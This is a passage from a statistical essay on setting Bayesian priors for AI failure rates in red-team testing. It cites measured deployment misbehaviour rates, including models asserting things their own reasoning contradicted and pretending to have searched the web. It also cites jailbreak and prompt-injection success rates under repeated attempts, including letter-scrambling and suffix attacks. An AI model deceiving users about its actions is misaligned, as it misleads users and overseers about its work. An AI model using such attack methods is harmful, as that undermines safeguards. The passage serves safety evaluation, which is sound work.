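Default priors from the literature give very different answers, so an analyst who adopts one is still choosing a floor. *Against Arianism 2* repeats Gelman's advice to keep the average log-odds in a logistic model between -5 and 5. A log-odds of -5 is a rate of 0.67%. After 500 trials without a failure, the exact upper bound is 0.60%, so anyone who treated the advice as a strict limit would have to conclude that the failure rate is above that bound.

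Gelman and colleagues (2008) note that a Cauchy prior with a scale of 2.5 on the baseline log-odds would mean that the baseline rate is probably between 1% and 99%, which may make no sense for rare diseases. They therefore recommend a scale of 10 for the baseline, which they describe as expecting a rate between 10^-9 and 1-10^-9.

Because a Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, it gives only a 71% probability to that wide range. About 14% of the prior probability is on rates below one in a billion. After 500 trials without a failure, this rises to 46%, and the probability of a rate below one in a million is 64%. The paper's default is meant to be vague about the baseline while stabilising the other coefficients, and it does that well, but it was not proposed as a considered opinion about whether a system fails less than once in a billion uses.

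The shape of the prior matters even more than its scale. Stan's case study presents the normal and Cauchy distributions as alternative shapes for a weakly informative prior. If both have a scale of 2.5 on the log-odds, 500 clean trials give these results:

| Prior on the log-odds | 95% upper bound | Probability that p is below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2.5 | 0.6% | about 1 in 400,000 |
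| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 0.17% | 49% |

A Cauchy prior has heavy tails, so the data can still move the estimate if the failure rate turns out to be surprisingly high. On the log-odds scale, the heavy tails also give weight to failure rates very close to zero, where a small test would probably find no failures that could correct the prior.

### Why checking the prior does not help

A prior predictive check quickly showed the problem with the vague air-pollution priors, and it can be applied here too. Before a test of 500 trials, the log-uniform prior gives a 63% probability of no failures with a floor of 10^-8 and 75% with a floor of 10^-12. A red-teamer who often sees clean tests would find both predictions reasonable, so both versions of the prior pass this check, which the uniform prior fails.

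Evans and Jang's definition distinguishes between the two floors, but for an irrelevant reason. If an analyst believes the prior with the floor of 10^-8 but uses the one with the floor of 10^-12, the expected share of tests that conflict with the prior used, at the 5% threshold, rises to about 7.5%. All of those conflicts come from tests in which more than a quarter of the trials fail. A test with no failures cannot conflict with either prior, because that is the most probable result under both.

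Gelman and colleagues (2017) explain that weakly informative priors usually work because the values they disfavour would produce data that "look strange". A failure rate of 30% would produce strange data for a well-defended model. But rates of one in a million and one in a trillion would both almost certainly produce 500 passes in 500 trials, so the test can't distinguish them. A much larger test could, but developers who could run one would have little need for the prior.

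A failure rate also has no natural lower limit like the one for particles in air. A language model that samples its words at random may assign a harmful answer some tiny probability, but we can't infer from this whether the probability is 10^-7 or 10^-30. Analysts who agree that high failure rates are unphysical can therefore still disagree about whether a test with no failures makes a rate below one in a million likely. To settle this, they would need evidence about how often comparable models fail.

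## Which failure rates are implausible for a frontier model?

Developers and academics have published enough measurements to check different priors against, but their papers use "failure rate" to mean several things. It may be the chance that an ordinary turn of conversation goes wrong, the chance that a model complies with a prompt asking for something harmful, or the chance that an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. These can differ by a factor of a thousand for the same model and kind of harm.

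Failure rates in ordinary use are low partly because few people ask for anything harmful. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, helped with violence or related crimes in 15.9 of every 100,000 turns. The model therefore complied with 1.6% of requests for such help if one turn in 100 contained one, or 16% if only one in 1,000 did. A prior for the rate per turn has to account for both what users ask for and how the model responds.

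### Ordinary use

The paper gives the detailed results of OpenAI's simulated deployments, in which a new model replies to past conversations. A grader model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on its real conversations. The 1.3 million conversations came from four GPT-5-series models, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4.

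GPT-5.4's observed rates ran from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 turns, and 15 of the 20 rates were between 1 and 100. The most common failure was presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise. The model gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns.

A cap of 1% on the failure rate would not have excluded any of these 20 behaviours. A cap of 0.1% would have wrongly excluded five, including misstating or inventing tool results. Gelman's advice to keep the average log-odds between -5 and 5, taken as a strict limit, would have excluded all 20, because even the most common failure has log-odds of -5.7. The table shows how much probability some of the priors from earlier sections assign to the full range of GPT-5.4's rates.

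| Prior on the failure rate | Probability of a rate between 2.2 and 322.3 per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.32% |
| Jeffreys | 3.3% |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3,1/3) | 6.8% |
| Normal on the log-odds, standard deviation 1 | about 1 in 200 million |
| Normal on the log-odds, standard deviation 2.5 | 1.1% |
| Cauchy on the log-odds, scale 2.5 | 5.8% |
| Flat in log p, floor at 10^-8 | 27% |

The uniform, Jeffreys and neutral priors put almost all the rest of their probability above 0.32%, where none of the 20 rates fell. The objection that these priors favour unreasonably high rates is correct for ordinary chatbot use.

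The lower end of the observed range is much weaker evidence. OpenAI tracks behaviours it already knows models show, so its list is unlikely to include very rare ones. The researchers also searched for unknown kinds of misbehaviour and found none in GPT-5.4's conversations, but they assumed their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, the search rules out rates above about 1 in 35,000. The study therefore can't show whether most untracked failures happen once in a million turns or once in a billion.

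It does contain one example of a rate near one in a million. Praise or assistance for extremist causes occurred in about 0.1 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5, the oldest of the four models. The rate was 2.0 for GPT-5.1, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. The early figures are imprecise because samples of about 200,000 conversations can contain only a handful of such cases. Still, a cap set just above GPT-5's rate would have been too low for all three later models.

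### How well OpenAI could predict the rates

The median error of the GPT-5.4 forecasts was a factor of about 1.5. The researchers fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. Five forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, all of them too low. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2.

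Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the environment. But a tester with a new model does not know in advance which behaviours the simulation will get wrong, so a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 should leave some probability for rates 20 times higher.

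A forecast that needed no simulation did about as well. It assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2, and it also had a median error of about 1.5, with a largest error of about 5. By the researchers' main scoring rule, the simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The simulation was more useful where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 such cases.

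These are averages over changing conditions. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI also changed system prompts during that time. A prior that allows only small differences from the previous model would be overconfident even if the new model were identical.

### What smoothing does to a zero count

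Williams and colleagues compare rates as ratios and fit some of them on a log scale, and neither is possible with a rate of zero. For these calculations, they replace K failures in N trials with

(K + 1/2) / (N + 1),

which is the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior. With a reasonable number of failures, the added half makes little difference. GPT-5.4's rarest behaviour would appear about 15 times in 700,000 turns, and smoothing raises its estimated rate by about 3%.

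If there are no failures, the estimate depends only on N, the number of turns sampled. No failures in 700,000 turns gives an estimated rate of 1 in 1.4 million, and no failures in 200,000 gives 1 in 400,000. Anyone comparing the two would think one model was 3.5 times safer than the other, when the only difference is the sample size.

None of the 20 behaviours had a zero count in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the smoothing did no harm there. It did more harm in the study's comparison with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are prompts from real use that had previously led a model to misbehave. OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards. For each kind of disallowed content, the researchers fitted a line on a log scale relating three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their rates in ordinary use, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in ordinary use.

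| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 failures on challenging prompts | Predicted per 100,000 ordinary turns | Observed per 100,000 ordinary turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 |
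| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The prediction was within a factor of about two for the seven behaviours that had some failures on the challenging prompts. It was too low for the two that had none, by a factor of 16 for non-violent crime and more than 30 for extremism.

The extremism forecast was based on almost no information. None of the three earlier models had failed on those prompts either, so their smoothed rates could differ only if OpenAI had used different numbers of prompts. The line therefore related the size of each test to the model's failure rate in ordinary use. For non-violent crime, the earlier models had failed on 7.7% to 16.3% of the prompts, and the smoothed rate for zero failures was far outside that range.

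In earlier examples, the Jeffreys prior made estimates too high after a test with no failures. Here it contributed to estimates that were too low, because on a log scale a zero count smoothed by the prior looks like a precise measurement of a very small rate. The two results also show that a model can pass a test of difficult prompts and still fail dozens of times in a few hundred thousand ordinary conversations.

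### Prompts that ask for something harmful

The same table shows that a cap suited to ordinary use is too low for harmful prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on more than 10% of the challenging prompts in two of the nine categories, and on more than 1% in seven. Testers also cannot use a fixed factor to convert one kind of rate into the other, because the rate on challenging prompts was about 60 times the rate in ordinary use for sexual content and over 1,200 times for graphic violence.

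Failure rates per harmful prompt also depend on the product. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat website's system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. A tester may need to adjust a prior for one of these products before using it for the other.

An average over prompts also hides how much they differ. Angell and colleagues provide the best data on this, from their experiment with 313 harmful prompts, 10,000 sampled answers to each, and five small open-weight models. We can use their results for a prior predictive check. If each prompt's failure rate is a separate draw from the Jeffreys prior, the expected share of prompts with no failure in N samples is approximately

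1/√(πN).

For N = 10,000, this is 0.56%, or about 2 of the 313 prompts. The uniform prior implies 0.01%, the neutral prior implies 2.3%, and a prior flat in log p with a floor at 10^-8 implies 47%. The observed shares differed greatly between models.

| Model | Harmful answers on a single pass | Prompts with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples | Value of *a* that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 82.1% | 0.03 |
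| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 72.9% | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 36.1% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 26.0% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 0.5% | 0.65 |

By this measure, the Jeffreys prior fits the least safe model, Llama-3.2-1B, almost perfectly. The other four models have 46 to 146 times as many unbroken prompts as it predicts. Anyone who gives each prompt its own Jeffreys prior, as Longjohn and colleagues do, is assuming that failure rates vary across prompts much as they do for Llama-3.2-1B.

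The last column gives *a* for a Beta(*a*,*b*) distribution whose mean is the single-pass rate and which matches the share of unbroken prompts. The fit is rough because the single pass always used the most probable next word, and sampled answers may have a different average failure rate. But for the four safer models, doubling or halving the assumed mean changes *a* by only 10% to 15%.

The values of *a* for the safer models are closer to Haldane's prior than to Jeffreys' prior. These values describe how failure rates vary across prompts, not uncertainty about one model's overall rate. For the overall rate, a Beta prior with a tiny *a* gives bounds that are far too low after a small clean test, as an earlier section showed. Most prompts may have failure rates near zero while a few bad ones keep the average well above it. A tester who uses the distribution across prompts as the prior for a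 model's overall rate would ignore those few prompts.

Errors by the automated judge could account for some of the broken prompts. If all of Olmo's flagged prompts were mistakes, the judge's error rate on Olmo would be about 1 in 51,000 answers, so that is the most it could be. Removing errors at that rate from the other models' results leaves 11% of prompts broken for Phi-4, 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 68% for Llama-3.1-8B. Judge error could therefore explain most of Phi-4's result, but not the results for Qwen and the two Llama models, unless the judge makes more mistakes on their answers than on Olmo's.

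All five models are far weaker than frontier models, and frontier developers usually add filters. The check is therefore better evidence about the variety of shapes than about any particular value of *a*. A prior for a frontier model should allow values of *a* from a few hundredths to more than a half.

### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker who fails once can try again, and the parameter *a* also determines how quickly repeated attempts pay off. Suppose each prompt has its own chance of breaking on one attempt, and these chances follow a Beta(a,b) distribution. The prompts that survive N independent attempts are mostly those with a chance below about 1/N. Near zero, the Beta density is proportional to p^(a-1), so the share of prompts in that region is proportional to (1/N)^a. The share still unbroken after N attempts is therefore approximately

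C × N^(-a), where C = Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Putting in the Jeffreys values of 1/2 and 1/2 gives the 1/√(πN) of the prior predictive check.

An attacker needs twice as many attempts to halve the number of unbroken prompts when *a* is 1, four times as many when *a* is 1/2, and about 100 times as many when *a* is 0.15.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derived this law and tested it with 159 harmful requests. The tests ran three automated attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the answers with two judges, giving 12 combinations. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attacks had succeeded on between 72% and 100% of the requests. The fitted values of *a* ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, and the Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit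 test in nine of the 12 combinations.

The law can be used to predict the results of many attempts from a few. With 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.0 points and usually predicted too few broken requests. The simpler method's main weakness is that it treats a request that survived 100 attempts as unbreakable.

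The success rate on a single attempt is a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds machine-written suffixes to each request succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that scrambles letters and changes capitals. The letter-scrambling attack was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the suffix attack.

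Neither victim was a frontier model, but system cards for frontier models show similar behaviour. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, from tests in which attackers used hidden instructions to try to hijack the model while it operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

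If every attack had the same 17.8% chance of working, the chance of surviving 200 independent attempts would be about 1 in 10^17, yet more than a fifth of the cases survived. A Beta distribution of success rates that matches both figures has *a* of about 0.3, within the range that Feng and colleagues found. Two parameters can always match two figures, so this fit does not test the law for Opus 4.6. If the law holds, at least one of 2,000 attempts would succeed in about 89% of cases.

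A prior that rules out failure rates above 10% would be badly wrong for this kind of attacker, and even the Jeffreys prior, which puts half its probability on rates above 50%, is not absurd. The objection that noninformative priors give weight to rates nobody believes depends on who is using the model.

In a constrained coding environment, however, none of 200 attempts against the same model, Opus 4.6, succeeded, even though it had no safeguards. In Anthropic's browser test of the later Opus 5, no attack succeeded with the strongest safeguards on. Failure rates under determined attack therefore range from near zero to well over half, depending on the model, the product and the number of attempts.

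The failure rate per attempt can be very different from the failure rate per scenario. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, the share of scenarios that break at least once in 200 independent attempts could be anywhere from 0.41%, if a few scenarios broke every time and the rest never did, to 56%, if all scenarios were equally vulnerable.

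The law assumes attempts are independent, but human attackers and adaptive programs learn from their failures, so their success may rise faster than the law predicts. Attackers may also move to settings the developer did not test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Can the failure rate be exactly zero?

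If failure rates could be exactly zero, a prior that covers only positive rates would rule out the best case. For a model that samples freely, however, they can't be. At each step, a language model assigns a score z to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j).

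Every term is positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every answer of permitted length, including every harmful one, has a positive probability too.

The probability may still be tiny. If a model starts to comply with a request once in a million attempts, and gives a harmful answer in one in ten of those cases, the failure rate is 1 in 10 million. Angell and colleagues reweighted answers from a deliberately unsafe version of Phi-4 and estimated a harmful-answer probability of 5 × 10^-12 for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Direct sampling could not confirm an estimate that low. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same question was 0.0 because none of the reweighted samples was harmful, but a harmful answer may still be possible.

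Many products restrict which tokens a model can sample. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a limit such as 95%, then sets the probability of the rest to zero. If every harmful answer to a prompt needs at least one discarded token, the failure rate for that prompt is exactly zero. If the software always picks the most probable token, each prompt has a failure rate of either 0 or 1, provided the computation gives identical results every time. Feng and colleagues point out that the results often vary in practice.

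Truncation makes the failure rate zero only for a particular prompt and particular settings. With sampling off, Olmo's failure rate was zero on all but one of the 313 prompts, but about 55 of them produced a flagged answer once sampling was turned on. Anyone running an open-weight model can change this setting.

Filters reduce the failure rate, but usually not to zero. With a filter, the failure rate is the chance that the model produces harmful output times the chance that the filter misses it. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those failures, the overall rate is 1 in 10 million. The filter's miss rate has to be measured on the model's actual failures, because the outputs that get past the model's training may also be the hardest to filter. For Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, a relative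 reduction of just over a quarter.

A failure rate of exactly zero is most believable when the system makes the harm impossible. An agent without credentials for a database cannot delete it, whatever text the model produces, provided that the permission system has no flaws and the agent can't obtain credentials elsewhere. The uncertainty is then about the permission system, and hundreds of harmless runs by the model provide little evidence about that.

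### Giving zero its own probability

A continuous prior, such as any Beta distribution with positive parameters, gives p = 0 a probability of zero. To allow for a failure rate of exactly zero, the analyst has to put a lump of probability w, called a point mass, on p = 0 and spread the remaining 1-w over positive rates. Etz and Wagenmakers credit Haldane's 1932 paper with an early use of a prior that combines a point mass with a continuous distribution.

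After n trials without a failure, the probability that p is exactly zero becomes

w / (w + (1-w)m),

where m is the chance of a clean test under the continuous part of the prior. The table shows the result after 500 clean trials for two starting values of w.

| Continuous part of the prior | Chance that 500 trials are clean (m) | Probability of p = 0, starting from 50% | Probability of p = 0, starting from 1% |
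|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.2% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Jeffreys | 2.5% | 97.5% | 28.6% |
| Flat in log p, floor at 10^-8 | 63% | 61% | 1.6% |

The uniform prior is the most pessimistic continuous prior, but it leads to the most optimistic conclusion when combined with a point mass at a failure rate of zero. With a uniform prior on positive rates, an analyst who starts out 99% sure that the model can fail ends up 83.5% sure that it can't after 500 trials without a failure. The expected number of failures in ten million uses is about 20,000 without the point mass, about 3,300 with it, and about 40 if the analyst starts out only 50% sure that the model can fail.

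The clean test provides almost no evidence for such a conclusion. Its result is only 1.0005 times as probable if the failure rate is zero as if the rate is one in a million. Most of the apparent evidence for zero comes from comparing it with the high rates that are likely under the uniform prior. When believable rates replace those, as in the table's last row, 500 trials barely change the probability that the rate is exactly zero.

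A point mass therefore needs a justification based on the system, such as the agent lacking a permission it would need to cause the failure. Without one, it only gives extra probability to rates too small for the test to detect, and a lower floor does that more openly.

### How low a rate is believable?

At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of about 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of 10^-12 per message would produce about one failure a year. For most harms, a developer has no reason to distinguish between 10^-12 and anything lower. But the choice of floor still affects the estimate, as the earlier comparison showed.

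Small changes in wording provide a more useful limit. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each prompt, without trying to trick the target model. The most harmful paraphrase of the gender question raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3, a factor of 300 million. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. These are the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical one would have a smaller effect.

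Even so, the worst wording can determine the average. If users chose equally often among the original question and its 25 paraphrases, Phi-4's average failure rate would be at least 1.5 × 10^-3 divided by 26, or about 1 in 17,000. The original wording's failure rate of 5 × 10^-12 would barely affect that average.

In any sampling frame, the average failure rate can be below one in a billion only if fewer than one use in a million has a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 or more. A rate of one in a trillion is believable for a single fixed prompt. For a chatbot that answers anyone in any wording, a rate below one in a billion is hard to believe if users often ask about the harm, as with insults or dubious medical advice. It is easier to believe for a harm that almost nobody requests, because the dangerous prompts may be rarer than one in a million. That rarity doesn't protect against an attacker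 who deliberately searches for those prompts.

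## How can a weakly informative prior be built for a red-team test?

A tester can base a prior for a new model on failure rates measured on earlier models, if those rates cover the same kind of failure in the same kind of use. The tester then has to decide how much the new model's failure rate might differ from the earlier ones, and check what the prior implies before running the test.

### The sampling frame and the earlier results

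Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new chatbot gives usable instructions for credit card fraud when asked. Testers will draw 500 requests at random from a pool of such requests that users sent to the developer's earlier models. They will send each one once to the new model, with the product's normal settings and filters, and score the answers with an automated judge.

The frame has to be chosen before the prior because it determines which past results are relevant. A failure rate per ordinary conversation would be far too low for a red-team test, and the success rate of attackers who keep retrying would probably be too high. Reports from red-teamers who searched until they found a prompt that worked don't provide a rate because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure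 occurs.

The developer ran the same test on its three previous models. The oldest failed on 8 of 500 requests, the next on 5 and the latest on 2, for a total of 15 failures in 1,500 requests, or 1%.

Drug companies face similar questions when they reuse data from old trials. In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA, the US drug regulator, asks whether the old data come from a similar population, whether researchers measured the outcome the same way, and how recent the data are. The FDA also prefers individual patient records to published summaries. The equivalent for a red-team test is to keep the old transcripts, so testers can rescore them if the judge has changed.

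### How much should the earlier results count?

Counting the 1,500 earlier trials as if they were trials of the new model gives a Beta(15,1485) prior, with a 95% probability that the new model's failure rate is between 0.56% and 1.56%. After 500 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound would be 1.09%, well above the 0.60% bound from the new trials alone.

Kerman advises never taking earlier data at face value, and counting them as a smaller number of trials instead. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, does this by raising the likelihood of the earlier data to a power λ between 0 and 1. If the earlier tests had S failures in N trials, and Beta(a₀,b₀) is the prior that the analyst would have used without them, the result is

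Beta(a₀ + λS, b₀ + λ(N-S)),

a special case of the formula in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

With λ = 1/30 and a₀ and b₀ close to zero, the 15 failures in 1,500 trials count as half a failure in 50 trials. Rounding slightly gives a Beta(0.5,50) prior, which we can call the broad prior. It has a mean of 1% and a median of 0.46%, and gives a 90% probability that the failure rate is between 1 in 25,000 and 3.8%. This range includes the rates of all three earlier models, as well as rates a hundred times lower than their average and almost four times higher.

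The earlier data don't determine λ, so the tester chooses 1/30 by looking at the resulting range and asking whether new safety training, filters or abilities could move the rate outside it. A wide range is sensible, since one of GPT-5.4's measured rates differed from its predecessor's by a factor of about five.

The decline from 8 failures to 5 to 2 is weak evidence of a trend. If all three models had a true rate of 1%, the oldest and latest would still differ by six or more failures about 8% of the time. Someone who expects the decline to continue might choose a mean of 0.1%. Keeping *a* at 0.5 then gives Beta(0.5, 500), the optimistic prior. It puts 95% probability on rates below 0.38%, so it nearly rules out a new model that fails as often as the latest one did.

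### What the priors imply before the test

The prior predictive distribution turns each prior into statements that a red-teamer can judge from experience.

| Failures in 500 trials | Probability under Beta(0.5,50) | Probability under Beta(0.5,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 71% |
| 1 or 2 | 23% | 24% |
| 3 to 9 | 30% | 5% |
| 10 or more | 17% | 0.02% |

Someone who had seen 8, 5 and 2 failures would probably accept the middle column. The last column is harder to accept because it gives only about a 5% probability to three or more failures, and two of the three earlier models failed that often.

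As another check, Kerman recommends working out the posterior for several possible results in advance and confirming that everyone involved is comfortable with it. With 3 failures in 500 trials, the observed rate is 0.60%. The posterior mean would be 0.64% under the broad prior and 0.35% under the optimistic prior. The optimistic prior would also leave only a 10% probability that the true rate is above the observed one. A regulator who saw these figures before the test could object before anyone knew whom the objection would favour.

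### How many clean trials is the prior worth?

Compared with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5,0.5), the broad prior, Beta(0.5,50), adds the equivalent of 49.5 trials without a failure to the test, and the optimistic prior, Beta(0.5,500), adds 499.5. The FDA suggests reporting this kind of figure, called the effective sample size, along with its ratio to the size of the planned trial. The ratio is about 10% for the broad prior and 100% for the optimistic one.

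A weakly informative prior is supposed to contain less information than is available, and the available information is 1,500 trials with 15 failures. The optimistic prior isn't weak, because it relies on 500 clean trials that nobody ran.

But the number of trials a prior is worth depends on the starting point. After 500 clean trials, the broad prior gives a 95% upper bound of 0.35%. An exact frequentist bound that low would require about 860 clean trials, so by this measure the prior is worth about 360 trials instead of 50. About 280 of those come from the weight the Jeffreys prior puts near zero, not from the earlier models. The optimistic prior gives a bound of 0.19%, which would require about 1,560 clean trials with the exact frequentist method.

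### Choosing *a*

The parameter *a* controls the low end of the prior, and some statisticians fix it at 1, as Jovanovic and Levy did in 1997. With *a* = 1, the 95% upper bound after *n* clean trials is about 3/(*n*+*b*), so *b* adds to the number of trials. Winkler and colleagues call this restriction arbitrary and show that priors with the same mean can give very different results when *a* is 1 rather than 0.5. In the fraud example, a Beta(1,99) prior also has a mean of 1%, but its upper bound after the clean test is 0.50% instead of 0.35%.

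The mean of a Beta prior is *a*/(*a*+*b*), so a tester who wants a lower mean has to raise *b*, which adds imaginary clean trials, or lower *a*, which moves probability towards a failure rate of zero. For a prior mean of 1 in 10,000 with *a* kept at 0.5, *b* must be about 5,000, ten times the size of the test. No Beta prior can combine a very low mean, a moderate *a* and a small number of imaginary trials.

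Discounting the earlier data can therefore be less cautious than it sounds, because it shrinks the count of earlier failures along with the passes and so lowers *a*. The table shows the results after 500 clean trials, first with a₀ and b₀ at zero and then with both at 1/3, the values in Kerman's neutral prior.

| Share of the 1,500 earlier trials counted | Mean, starting from zero | 95% bound, starting from zero | Mean, starting from 1/3 | 95% bound, starting from 1/3 |
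|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75% | 1.09% | 0.77% | 1.11% |
| 1/10 | 0.23% | 0.60% | 0.28% | 0.69% |
| 1/30 | 0.09% | 0.35% | 0.15% | 0.48% |
| 1/150 | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.34% |
| None | no posterior | no posterior | 0.07% | 0.29% |

If the tester starts with a₀ and b₀ at zero and gives each earlier trial 1/150 of its full weight, the prior is Beta(0.1, 9.9). This prior carries only as much information as ten trials, and it comes entirely from data in which 1% of trials failed. The posterior then gives a 49% probability that the new model fails less than once in a million requests. *Error-Controlled Borrowing* calls letting a₀ and b₀ go to zero the weakly informative limit, but that name is misleading for tests with no failures, because the limit is Haldane's prior.

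### Matching the median instead of the mean

Kerman's remedy is to put the neutral prior underneath every informative one:

Beta(1/3 + mp₀, 1/3 + m(1-p₀)),

where p₀ is the earlier failure rate and m is the number of earlier trials that the tester is willing to count. The prior's median is then approximately p₀. Once the new test has at least one failure, the posterior median is approximately a weighted average of p₀ and the new observed rate, with weights m and n.

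For the fraud example, m = 50 and p₀ = 1% give Beta(0.83, 49.8). Its median is about 1%, but its mean is well above that because the distribution is strongly skewed.

Kerman compares this with matching a mean and a 95th percentile, the method behind the contrast-agent prior. For a drug study in which 2 of 1,400 patients on placebo had an adverse event, that method gave Beta(0.042,29.38). Kerman then imagined a second trial with the same result. The posterior gave only a 41% probability that the true rate was above the observed one, even though the new trial was almost 50 times larger than the prior's nominal size. A prior with a small *a* can therefore pull an estimate down even when its nominal size is tiny compared with the data.

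Matching the median also has limits. With p₀ at 1% and m at 1, the prior gives a 77% probability that the rate is above 1%, because one imaginary trial carries little information about a rate of 1 in 100. The tester has to make m large enough for mp₀ to matter, so a very low p₀ again creates the problem of needing many imaginary trials.

### A normal prior on the log-odds

A normal prior on the log-odds lets the tester set the centre and the spread separately. Lemoine (2019), in *Moving beyond noninformative priors*, advises ecologists to choose a modest spread, because very wide normal priors produce extreme predictions. For a rare failure, the tester also has to move the centre below zero, since log-odds of zero mean a failure rate of 50%.

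A rate of 1% has log-odds of -4.6, and multiplying a small rate by ten adds about 2.3 to its log-odds. A normal prior on the log-odds with a mean of -4.6 and a standard deviation of 2.3 therefore gives odds of about two to one that the failure rate is within a factor of ten of 1%. This prior gives a 20% probability of no failures in 500 trials, which is reasonable given the earlier results.

The table repeats the analysis with all of these priors.

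| Prior | Mean after 0 in 500 | 95% bound after 0 in 500 | Probability of a rate below 1 in a million after 0 in 500 | Mean after 3 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20% | 0.60% | 0.05% | 0.80% |
| Jeffreys | 0.10% | 0.38% | 2.5% | 0.70% |
| Broad, Beta(0.5,50) | 0.09% | 0.35% | 2.6% | 0.64% |
| Median-matched, Beta(0.83,49.8) | 0.15% | 0.48% | 0.2% | 0.70% |
| Normal on the log-odds | 0.11% | 0.37% | 0.02% | 0.62% |
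| Optimistic, Beta(0.5,500) | 0.05% | 0.19% | 3.6% | 0.35% |

With three failures, every prior except the optimistic one gives a mean between 0.62% and 0.80%. With no failures, the broad and normal priors give almost the same bound, but the probabilities they assign to a rate below one in a million differ by a factor of more than 100. This difference comes from the normal distribution's thin tails, not from anything the tester knows about the model. A tester can reasonably report the bound from these priors, but should not report that probability as a finding.

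The broad prior also changes the Jeffreys result very little, because it adds the equivalent of only 50 trials to a test of 500. Its main benefit here is that its predictions make sense before the test. In a test of 20 trials, the prior would lower the bound substantially.

### The robust mixture

A tester who likes the optimistic prior but worries that it is wrong might combine it with a vague one. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of combination, called a robust mixture prior. Such priors are popular in drug trials because they give earlier data less weight when new data disagree with the earlier data. For example, the tester could give a weight of 90% to Beta(0.5,500) and 10% to the uniform prior.

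The test results change the weights. If w is the starting weight of the optimistic part, and m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities of the observed result under the optimistic and uniform parts, the new weight of the optimistic part is

w m₁ / (w m₁ + (1-w) m₂).

For a clean test of 500 trials, m₁ is 70.7% and m₂ is 0.2%, so the optimistic part's weight rises from 90% to 99.97%.

| Failures in 500 trials | Weight on the optimistic part | Mean under the mixture | Mean under Beta(0.5,500) alone | Observed rate |
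|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.60% |
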